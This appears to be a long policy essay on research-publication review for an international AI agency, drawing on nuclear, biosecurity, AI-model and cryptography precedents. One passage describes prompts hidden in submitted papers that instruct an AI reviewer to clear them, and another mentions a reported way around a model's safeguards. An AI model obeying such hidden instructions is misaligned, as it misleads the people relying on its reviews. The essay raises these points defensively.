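Researchers could abuse these rules by submitting hundreds of papers at once and waiting for the review deadline to pass. The agency should therefore limit how many papers each team can have under review at a time. It should also require someone to record an initial judgment, within a day or two, of whether each paper could enable mass harm, so that a dangerous paper isn't released because nobody opened it.

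### The conferences of the United States, Britain and Canada

The United States, Britain and Canada had pooled much of their atomic research during the war, so a paper from one country could reveal the others' secrets. They adopted a common guide and met to revise it. The first conference, which Fuchs attended, took place in Washington on 14–16 November 1947 and led to a new guide dated 15 March 1948.

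The guide listed topics, what reviewers could release on each, and the exceptions. The 1948 version, for example, released the basic chemistry of all the elements but not the reactions used in secret processes. Reviewers applied the guide to individual papers, so the conferences could concentrate on the rules. The conferences also lowered some secrets one level at a time. In *U.S. Scientists Arrive In Britain*, a news report on the 1954 conference, a lawyer with the American delegation explains that the conference would move some top secret information down to secret and eventually decide what to publish.

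Many of the delegates had to use the rules they wrote. Manley and his fellow senior reviewers were American delegates to four of the conferences. The British minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that membership changed with the subjects under discussion, and that the conferences only made recommendations, which the countries then had to agree on (Hansard 1957). The American delegates also worked under written terms of reference from the Atomic Energy Commission.

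This made the system careful but slow. In February 1950 delegates met at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, to review the rules after the first Soviet bomb test, as *Talks on Atom Secrets* reported at the time. Norway was also building a small reactor without American plans. The delegates favoured releasing the designs of low-power research reactors, but the three countries did not agree on public release until late 1950, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Data* (1951). Physics Today's *Low Power Reactors* (1952) reports that the countries announced another revision in April 1952. They held six conferences by April 1953, but only four more by July 1974. An AI agency would have to revise its guide every few months.

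Some disputes were about money. Before the eighth conference, Willard Libby, an American commissioner, warned that if the conference released the method for producing heavy water, which some reactors need, other countries might soon compete with the United States in selling it. According to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, an official named Davis replied that those countries would still find it cheaper to buy from America. Commercial interest could also favour release. In 1972 the three Urenco countries, which had been coordinating their centrifuge rules with Washington, asked for looser rules so that they could sell the technology. They moved some of it into a less restricted category in 1974.

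Officials sometimes disagreed about whether a past release had been wise. In another extract from the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, Libby thought that releasing the principle of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, had helped the American programme. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, was less sure, because the Soviet Union had probably used the information to develop its own process. They were probably both right, and the guide gave them no way to weigh one effect against the other.

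The conferences are the best precedent for a joint review system, because three governments ran one for more than 25 years. But they were close allies, and the United States had written the first guide and held most of the secrets. Nine governments with competing AI companies would argue more, and a joint US-China laboratory would have no senior partner whose guide the other would accept as a starting point.

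### A panel, a majority or a veto

A technical panel would decide most quickly, and its members would understand the material. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers served as reviewers for the Atomic Energy Commission, and scientific staff ran the whole programme. But Manley thought no single person could know enough to judge the technical content, the policy and the political circumstances together. A panel of biologists can assess a paper on a virus but may not know that publishing it would wreck a negotiation with a neighbouring country. Scientists may also lean towards publishing because their careers depend on it.

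Giving each member a veto would reassure governments but push the agency towards secrecy. As with Euratom's rule that the most cautious member sets the security level, small chances of an objection add up. If each of nine members independently objects to 5% of harmless results, together they block about 37%. Officials also have an incentive to object, because they will seldom hear again about a useful paper they block but could lose their jobs over a dangerous one they let through.

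A member may not need its veto to keep a document classified. In 1953 Winston Churchill asked for a history of the atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States, and Canada helped edit it. University of Toronto Libraries' *Draft History and Revisions* shows that the Canadian government wanted to publish the history. Senior officials accepted that Canada was too weak to press the Americans, and the draft remained classified until January 1961.

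Manley describes a review process in which almost everybody can object. A general article by someone inside the atomic programme might go through ten offices and divisions of the commission, then the commissioners, a committee of Congress, the military and the State Department, and finally the President. Reviewers at each stage would raise objections, some of them incompatible. Manley called this "the obstacle course" and noted that an article might never get through it.

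A majority vote avoids most of this, but five members could still publish something that harms only one other member. For example, the agency's model might find a weakness in signalling software that only Japanese railways use. A paper about it wouldn't harm the other eight members. Originator control wouldn't protect Japan, because the agency made the discovery without information from Japan. A majority could also vote to publish a method that is worth little to most members but that one member's chip industry depends on.

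The Centre for Future Generations proposes that two independent expert boards give advice while a board of member representatives keeps ultimate control. That is a reasonable way to set policy, but a political board shouldn't vote on every conference talk.

The agency should probably let a technical panel decide ordinary cases under a guide that the members approve. If a member can show that publishing a result would put it at particular risk, it should get a delay of perhaps 90 days to protect itself, which only a vote of the members could extend. A two-thirds vote of the members should be able to overturn any panel decision, whether to release or to withhold. Releasing secrets that a member supplied would still require that member's consent, and releasing model weights would require a stricter rule, such as Forethought's double two-thirds vote.

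The rules also need a way to break deadlocks. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the President decided when the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon disagreed about releasing certain military data. The nine governments have no shared president, so the treaty should give the final decision to the senior reviewers or some other small group.

### Outcomes between publishing and withholding

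Reviewers who can only approve or refuse the release of a result will refuse too often. They should first consider whether part of the result can be released, or whether it can be shared with only some people.

| Outcome | What leaves | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything, but later | Defenders need time to act | The date may keep moving |
| Redaction | The paper without certain details | The danger lies in a few steps or numbers | Skilled readers may fill the gaps |
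| Summary for members | The finding and what to do about it | Governments need to prepare | Officials can't check the conclusion |
| Controlled disclosure | The full material, to chosen reviewers | Outsiders need a reason to trust a claim | Few people are qualified, and each could leak |
| Access without the weights | The model's answers | People need its abilities | Users can copy some abilities through distillation |

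A redaction can remove precision instead of a whole subject. The 1948 atomic guide allowed the release of methods for measuring isotopes, but for heavy elements it allowed only methods no more accurate than 0.1%. Similarly, an AI agency could publish the idea behind a training method and leave out the settings that took a year to find. This delays others less than it seems to if they are already working on the same problem. In February 1953 the United States released much of the technology of the calutron, a machine that separates uranium with magnets, but kept the shape of certain metal caps secret, although a Dutch team had already worked out its own.

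Access without the weights has an advantage over the other outcomes because the agency can revoke it. If someone uses a hospital's account to ask how to attack hospitals, the agency can close the account the same day. It could also give vetted researchers more freedom than ordinary users, for example through a version of the model with fewer refusals, without letting either group copy the weights.

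Controlled disclosure matters most when the agency makes a claim about safety. If it announces that its new model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, nobody outside can check this without seeing the test questions, and publishing those might help someone make a nerve agent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a solution for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, state exactly which version of the model they tested and how, and request one of three kinds of disclosure:

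- Public disclosure is the default. The authors release the prompts, code and scoring rules that others need to repeat the test.
- Controlled disclosure is for material that would be dangerous to publish. A confidential panel examines it and issues a public statement on whether the evidence is adequate.
- Restricted disclosure is for material that even the panel can't see. The authors explain why, and they have to weaken the claim.

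Under restricted disclosure, a developer could mention that it had seen no incidents in 90 days of use, but it couldn't use this as proof that the model was safe to release. This is the best idea in the proposal, because a developer that wants people to believe a strong claim has to show the evidence to someone. Reviewers could also challenge the kind of disclosure the authors requested, and the conference could reject a paper if its authors asked for confidentiality in bad faith.

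The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from unaffiliated academics and the staff of national AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and stay out of any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. One suitable expert could review material with no dangerous content, such as a large set of harmless test questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference cycle, because the secure facilities and legal agreements don't exist yet.

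An AI agency would already have secure rooms, but independent reviewers would be harder to find because the safety institutes in member countries belong to the governments that own the agency. The reviewers could at least include an expert from a member that opposed the release. If the members can agree on somebody, they could also include an expert from a country outside the agency, whose signature would probably persuade more people than all the others combined.

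### How many mistakes to expect

Reviewers will miss some hazardous results and withhold some harmless ones. Suppose the agency produces 1,000 results in a year and 20 of them are hazardous. Reviewers who catch 90% of the hazardous results will miss 2. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, they will withhold 49 harmless results along with the 18 hazardous ones, so 73% of what they withhold will be harmless. The share is this high, even with fairly accurate reviewers, because hazardous results are so rare.

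Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and which one it reduces depends on the rule. The table assumes that both reviewers are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Hazardous results missed | Harmless results withheld | Harmless share of what is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| Withhold if either objects | 0.2 | 96 | 83% |
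| Withhold only if both object | 3.8 | 2.5 | 13% |

The agency could use both of the two-reviewer rules. An objection from either reviewer would hold a result for a few weeks, and both would have to object to keep it secret for longer. Almost four missed results a year would be far too many where mass harm is possible, so in those cases one objection should be enough to withhold a result until an appeal. In practice, two reviewers with the same training will overlook some of the same dangers, so a second opinion is less useful than these figures indicate. Picking the second reviewer from a different field helps.

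The calculation also shows why appeals and expiry dates matter. If about three in four secrets were withheld by mistake, reviewing the withheld results again will correct far more errors than reviewing the published ones again. It would also take less work, since reviewers would have only 67 results to reread.

### Reviewing what AI systems write

A review procedure designed for human researchers could be overwhelmed by the number of manuscripts that AI systems produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge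 its closed model* (2026), so it could easily have produced more manuscripts.

As an illustration, suppose that two reviewers spend four hours each on every manuscript. The total is

722 × 2 × 4 = 5,776 hours,

or about 5,800. The Atomic Energy Commission's 120 reviewers would have needed more than a week of full-time work each, and they handled only about 1,200 documents in the whole of 1947.

The agency could avoid much of this work by clearing whole fields in advance. From 1948, directors of American atomic laboratories could release papers on listed subjects themselves, and by 1949 they and others outside the central office handled 60% of the 1,250 papers released. Most pure mathematics could go on such a list, but a method for breaking a widely used code could not. Reviewers could also examine related manuscripts together. If they spent the same eight hours on each of the 372 problems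 instead of on each manuscript, the total would fall to about 3,000 hours.

AI systems can take on some of the rest. A model could compare each manuscript with the guide, mark risky passages, look for the same result in public papers and suggest what to cut. If it cleared 650 of the 722 manuscripts, and human reviewers read the other 72 plus a random 65 of those it had cleared, the human work would fall to about 1,100 hours. The random check would reveal frequent mistakes, but if the model had wrongly cleared only six hazardous manuscripts, the check would have a slightly less than even chance of including any of them.

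Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a report that hidden prompts at a conference had caught AI-written peer reviews. A researcher, or an AI agent that had written the paper, could similarly hide an instruction telling the agency's model to clear it. The agency should strip hidden text from every submission before any model reads it. It should also count resubmissions, because someone with unlimited attempts will eventually find a wording that passes.

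If the same model writes the papers and reviews them, it may miss the same danger both times. The reviewing model should come from a different developer or at least a different training run, which may be awkward in an agency that exists to build one leading model. The reviewing model will be weakest on new kinds of danger, because neither the guide nor its training contains examples of them.

An AI reviewer can read everything the agency has ever released and detect when a new paper supplies the last missing piece of a dangerous method, which no human reviewer could do reliably. To check unreleased work the same way, it would need access to every compartment, which would make it as great a security risk as a coding assistant shared by all the teams. The agency should give this job to one isolated system that can return only a short warning to a senior reviewer, who then reads the papers and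 signs the decision.

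## How real publication decisions turned out

Nobody has used the ordered tests on a live case, but an agency can check whether they would have helped with past decisions. Four useful examples concern a flu virus, the hydrogen bomb, an AI model that can break into software, and a quantum method for breaking encryption. In each case somebody looked for a middle way between publishing everything and saying nothing, and only one attempt went roughly to plan.

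### The bird flu papers

By the autumn of 2011, two groups of virologists had submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people but doesn't readily spread between them. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

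The American government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), what to do. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could start a pandemic, but feared that the details would let others build the virus. In December 2011 it advised publishing the papers without those details. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH agreed and both journals delayed publication, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

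Some groups, such as laboratories that check birds for dangerous mutations, had a good reason to see the missing details, but no system existed for giving the details only to them. CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons also triggers export controls under American law, which would have made it impossible to share the missing details.

A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 advised full publication, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* notes. By the time the NSABB met again at the end of March, it had received revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

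The majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both airborne and highly dangerous. It also thought that the details could help with surveillance and vaccine stockpiles, and that redacting them might damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses were airborne and appeared to be as dangerous as the original. It doubted that existing surveillance could catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, whatever the papers revealed. All 18 experts had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but they still disagreed about what his virus could do, so a technical panel can't be relied on to settle the facts.

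The lack of a way to share the details also seems to have affected the outcome. According to CTV News, one member told reporters the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. The majority and the minority agreed that governments urgently needed a mechanism for sharing sensitive science.

On 19 April 2012, Collins announced that he and the US Health Secretary accepted the new advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). But Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, where ministers said he needed an export permit to send the details outside the European Union. One of them, Henk Bleker, thought the government could stop publication by refusing the permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Bleker granted the permit in late April, and *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June.

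Fouchier had applied for the export licence under protest. The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* reports that a Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013 and that his employer appealed. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Three years of litigation therefore didn't settle whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

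The ordered tests would have led to roughly the board's first answer. The papers could have helped someone cause mass harm, so they would have started as withheld. Defenders had no quick fix, but the authors could state the finding without the method, and health authorities needed a warning. The agency would then have faced the same problem as the board. It cannot use the "members-only" category until somebody has chosen the recipients, secured their computers and obtained the licences, so that work has to be done before the first dangerous result.

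Even a working channel might have leaked. If five people at each of 200 surveillance laboratories had received the details, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year would have been 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 laboratories it would have been about 10%, but many countries would then have had to watch for mutations without being told which ones. Restricted sharing of a biological recipe is probably useful only when a few laboratories can do most of the protective work.

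Twelve of the 18 voters supported publishing Fouchier's paper, exactly the two-thirds share suggested earlier for overturning a panel's decision. Under that rule, one more opponent would have kept the paper secret. The board itself complained about the timing, and wanted reviewers to identify such problems early in a project rather than when the manuscript was ready for a journal.

### The hydrogen bomb article

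In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the American magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was futile and gave the public a false sense of security. They sent a copy to the US Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

The department replied that parts of the article were secret. It didn't object to the rest, and it offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could print them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren banned publication of the disputed passages while the case continued.

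The two sides disagreed about how much was already public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported the government's case, swore that the article's main concepts did not appear in the open literature. In statements reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts for the defence answered that many competent scientists could work them out from public documents. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, about a declassified report that had been on open library shelves at Los Alamos.

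Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but he found concepts in the article that he could not find elsewhere, and he thought it gave a fuller and more accurate account than anything in print. He feared it would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, since only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He didn't think it was an instruction manual: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He also reasoned that if he wrongly banned the article, a later court could restore the magazine's rights, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. The ordered tests put mass harm before rivalry for the same reason.

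He had first offered both sides a panel that would have ten days to negotiate over the deletions. Its members would have been two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with suitable clearance. The parties declined, which is a pity, because the panel would have been much better equipped than a court to argue about individual sentences.

The ban lasted until September. On the 16th, a small Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that revealed the key principles of the bomb. The next day the Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and a Berkeley student paper, saying that there was nothing left to protect. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reports that the department was still considering criminal charges. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, according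 to Middle Tennessee State University's reference site on free speech law.

The lawsuit may have revealed more than the article did. A press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, describes officials who believed someone had leaked material from the government's secret court filings. In a note printed with Morland's article, the editors of The Progressive wrote that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than he had. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the officials' suspicions are consistent with their claim.

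On paper, the tests handle this case well. Morland's article wouldn't have counted as already public, because Warren thought it added something new. Mass harm would have made "withheld" the starting point, but the magazine could have published the argument about secrecy without the engineering, because the argument didn't depend on it. The defence experts counted only eleven lines in the two passages that described the basic secret. The Department of Energy had offered this kind of compromise in its first week, but the offer failed because the department had no power over the author.

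All six tests assume that the agency holds the only copy of the information. When an outsider rediscovers something, the agency should first ask whether an objection would do more harm than the publication. The lawsuit showed every reader that Morland had got something important right, and the officials who objected to particular passages showed which parts were right. An agency would do better to refuse all requests to check outside work, even work that is obviously wrong, so that a refusal doesn't reveal whether the work is correct.

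The government delayed the article by about six months. Warren believed that time could matter a great deal with weapons of this kind, and he may have been right. But a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would have needed years of industrial work, so reading one article six months later probably made little difference. The government's attempt to stop publication also prompted a public hunt for the secret.

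### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems before others had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

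About 50 organisations had access at first. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards, to the public, but the US export-control order interrupted access within three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner through its cloud business, had found the first widely known way around the safeguards.

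Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June bearing on whether the model was dangerous enough to justify this. It treated finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or run an attacker's code.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Earlier claims that the two models were about equal relied partly on results from a previous version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic never gave to its partners, and partly on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

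The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. In other projects, its reports contained fewer false alarms than those of earlier models, which saves a lot of human work.

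This supports the restriction, because withholding Mythos Preview kept attackers from using its unusual skill at turning a flaw into a working attack. The figure of 10,000 flaws suggests a slightly different reason, but if older models could already find flaws, the restriction didn't stop attackers from finding them. Attackers need the skill at building attacks more than defenders do. Defenders also use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, and the partners had access to it.

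Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the release of Fable 5. If half of the computers still unpatched get a fix each month, slightly under a quarter would remain unpatched after nine weeks. Makers had only a week or two to fix flaws that the partners found in late May, and some would not have finished writing a patch. Anthropic could have waited longer, but not indefinitely, because a seven-month lead over the trend means that other developers would probably have similar models by about November.

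Access for governments was uneven. The British government was among those that got to test the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done before. Anthropic also worked with the US government on expanding Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, described the programme at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies".

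All the named launch partners were based in the United States, so a hospital system in Brazil or a ministry in Poland had to rely on its suppliers being among them. This worked to some extent, because a patch from Microsoft or Cisco protects customers everywhere, but it didn't help with software used in only one country.

Organisations that had access could also lose it. After the export-control order, US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over Fable 5, had a reasonable complaint, and so would the British institute if, as reported, it missed testing Mythos 5.1. Both depended on access that a company or a foreign government could withdraw.

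Applying the tests would have led to much the same decisions Anthropic made. A model that can write working attacks is withheld at first, defenders get it before anyone else, and the developer announces what the model can do without releasing it. But the sixth test concerns who is exposed to the danger, so applying it would have put foreign power companies and health services on the list of defenders early, instead of starting with the largest technology firms. A joint agency should find this easier than a company, at least for its own members, because each government could nominate the organisations that most need help.

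### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and electronic passports. A large enough quantum computer could break it, but none that large exists yet. Engineers want to know how large it would have to be so they can judge how quickly to switch to newer methods that quantum computers can't easily break.

On 31 March 2026, researchers at Google and several partners published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). They calculated that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier work had suggested. A machine that had done part of the calculation in advance could find the key to a Bitcoin payment in about nine minutes, roughly the time the network takes to record one.

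The team published the estimate but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that the computer would run. Babbush and colleagues argued that the estimate had to be public because people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs will put off protecting themselves. They withheld the circuits because replacing cryptography takes much longer than the few months that a software maker usually gets to fix a flaw, and some old Bitcoin can't be moved to safety because its owners have lost their keys. The team had consulted the US government, and Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other researchers to do the same.

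An estimate without the method behind it is hard to believe, so the team added a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The team published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit, so that it couldn't swap the circuit later.
2. It wrote a public program that takes a circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs, checks every answer, and confirms that the circuit stays within stated limits on size.
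3. The program derived the random inputs from the circuit itself, so the team couldn't simply choose easy ones.
4. A software tool produced a short proof that the program had run on the secret circuit and finished without finding an error.

The circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve, the step of the attack that takes the most computation. If it gave wrong answers on one input in a thousand, its chance of passing all 9,024 checks would be 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 8,000. The checks are good enough because the attack still works if the circuit occasionally fails.

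The proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In April the security company Trail of Bits showed in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that bugs in the program let a false proof pass. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific results were unaffected.

The secret lasted two months. On 1 June a French researcher published full details of circuits that needed similar resources, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). They used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Then more than a hundred people and their AI agents joined an open contest to improve on such circuits. By 26 July their best score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of these operations, was more than 50% below Google's, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long,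 Pender and colleagues, 2026). The comparison isn't exact because the contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted to the real attack also used fewer qubits and fewer of these operations than Google's.

Gidney (2026), one of Google's authors, concluded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the experiment had failed. He explains that the main idea was already in a paper the team had published four months earlier on a different problem. Both problems depend heavily on multiplication, so anyone who read the earlier paper with the new claim in mind could connect the two. He hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

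Gidney also thinks that zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share research of this kind, even when the team hasn't already revealed the idea. Announcing a secret attracts people to a problem that few were working on, and the announcement led directly to the contest. People who know that a solution exists don't spend time wondering whether to look for it. Criminals and spies also learn from the proof whom to threaten. He now favours publishing openly. Another co-author, Justin Drake, called the approach "academic censorship with ZK", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, and later helped write up the contest.

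The timing fits Gidney's account. He had found the improvement about a year before he wrote, so it stayed secret for about ten months while nobody else knew about it, but for only two months after the announcement. Part of the difference may be chance, and the earlier paper had been out for only the last four of those ten months. Still, the announcement very probably made the secret come out sooner.

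Google's decision satisfies most of the ordered tests. The team separated the finding from the method and warned those at risk while they still had time to act. But the decision fails the first test, which asks whether others can easily derive the result, and the team had good reason to think they could. An agency should give this question to someone who has just reread everything it has published, because its own papers are the most likely source of whatever others would need to derive the result. Google should have either published the circuits or said nothing about them and accepted that people would doubt the estimate.

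Zero-knowledge proofs could still have a narrower use inside a joint agency. The agency could in principle prove to member governments that an unpatched flaw exists without showing their hackers how to exploit it. This works only for claims that a program can check, so most safety claims would still need controlled disclosure to human reviewers.

### What made restricted sharing work

| Decision | What was kept back | Who could use it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
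|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Details of the altered viruses | Nobody new, for lack of a legal channel | About six months | New advice, then approval by two governments |
| Hydrogen bomb article | The technical passages | People involved in the court case | About six months | A newspaper printed similar material |
| Mythos Preview | Use of the model | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
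| Google's circuits | The circuits | The team | Two months | A researcher worked them out |

Mythos Preview is the only case in which people given restricted access did much with it, and the only one in which the holder chose when to stop. Anthropic could also cut off a partner because it had never handed over the weights, whereas the other three secrets were ideas, which can't be taken back once shared.

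Preparation mattered too. Anthropic announced its model and its partners on the same day, and the partners owned the software that needed repair. The NSABB recommended restricted sharing and only afterward found that nobody could carry it out. The half of Google's plan meant to warn people worked without a restricted channel, because those people could act on the estimate alone.

How long Google's circuits stayed secret depended more on how many people could work them out for themselves than on Google's security. Nobody broke in to get them. An agency that withholds a training method will be in the same position, because thousands of researchers work on similar problems, many of them with AI agents that can try ideas day and night. It should expect the method to stay secret for only months and should avoid advertising that it has one.

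This limits what the agency can learn from the one success. Most of its restricted results will be methods and findings, which are much more like the circuits and the flu papers than like a model behind a login page. The agency should therefore let others use a result without explaining it to them, where it can. For example, it could let a member's health ministry submit virus samples to a model that recognises dangerous mutations, but keep the list of mutations secret. The ministry would learn which samples to worry about, and only a patient user with many samples could reconstruct the list.

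## The costs of secrecy and the checks on it

The agency's secrecy will also keep information from people who mean no harm, such as researchers who would have built on a result and engineers who needed to know about a danger. Outsiders will reasonably ask why they should trust a laboratory they can't inspect. The agency can answer some of their objections without publishing its secrets.

### What wartime patent secrecy did to invention

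The best measurement of these costs comes from American patents. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Disobeying an order soon carried a risk of two years in prison, and there was no appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

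Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end as a natural experiment. A secrecy order on a 1940 application delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order on a 1945 application hardly delayed it at all, so Gross could compare long secrecy with short. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Gross identified 8,475 of the orders from archives, and 6,353 of the applications they covered had become patents by 1979. Gross left out the Manhattan Project.

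Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. The estimates imply that a firm with all its wartime applications in a field under secrecy was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the initial gap was 67 points. Gross thinks firms did less research, because patenting changed less at large firms, which would find it easier to switch to trade secrets. Some firms may still have kept inventing without filing patents.

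Long secrecy also seems to have reduced follow-up inventions by others for a few years, but not permanently. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for field and year. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded.

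Gross found no such loss of citations for firms that held government research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This is mildly encouraging for the members-only category, but the firms also had a guaranteed customer, so sharing may not explain the result.

The orders kept inventions secret, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. The study does not show that secrecy slowed American invention as a whole, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The clearest losers were small firms outside the war effort. For an AI agency, the equivalent would be a startup or university group that a member government pressed to keep its work secret, which is another reason to ask outsiders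 for restraint instead of ordering it.

### How much official secrecy is unnecessary

Unnecessary secrets do the same harm as necessary ones and bring no benefit, but estimates of how many there are vary widely. In 1970 a Pentagon task force concluded that the government could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%, as Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee. Blanton, a self-declared sceptic about official secrecy, recalls that insiders gave a bipartisan commission in the 1990s an estimate of only 5 to 10%.

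The most solid number comes from appeals. *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* cites official figures for the 2015 fiscal year, when US agencies decided 814 challenges to classification and overturned 411 of them, just over half, in whole or in part. People mostly challenge decisions that look wrong, and a partial release counts as an overturned decision, so these figures don't show that half of all secrets are needless.

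The other two figures are opinions. The task force gave 90% as an upper limit, and the insiders were defending their own work. Nobody knows how much material the government classifies, and nobody has taken a random sample of it. The earlier illustration, in which 73% of withheld AI results were harmless, falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any number.

The financial cost of secrecy is easier to measure. Eddington (2023) puts the government's own cost of keeping secrets at $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017. If costs were proportional to the number of secrets, needless secrets would waste about $1.8 billion a year if they made up 10% of the total, and about $9.2 billion if they made up 50%. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the 1990s commission's report, argues that avoiding needless secrets would free resources for the ones that matter. This argument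 is even stronger for an AI agency, which would run short of cleared reviewers and secure rooms long before it ran out of money.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

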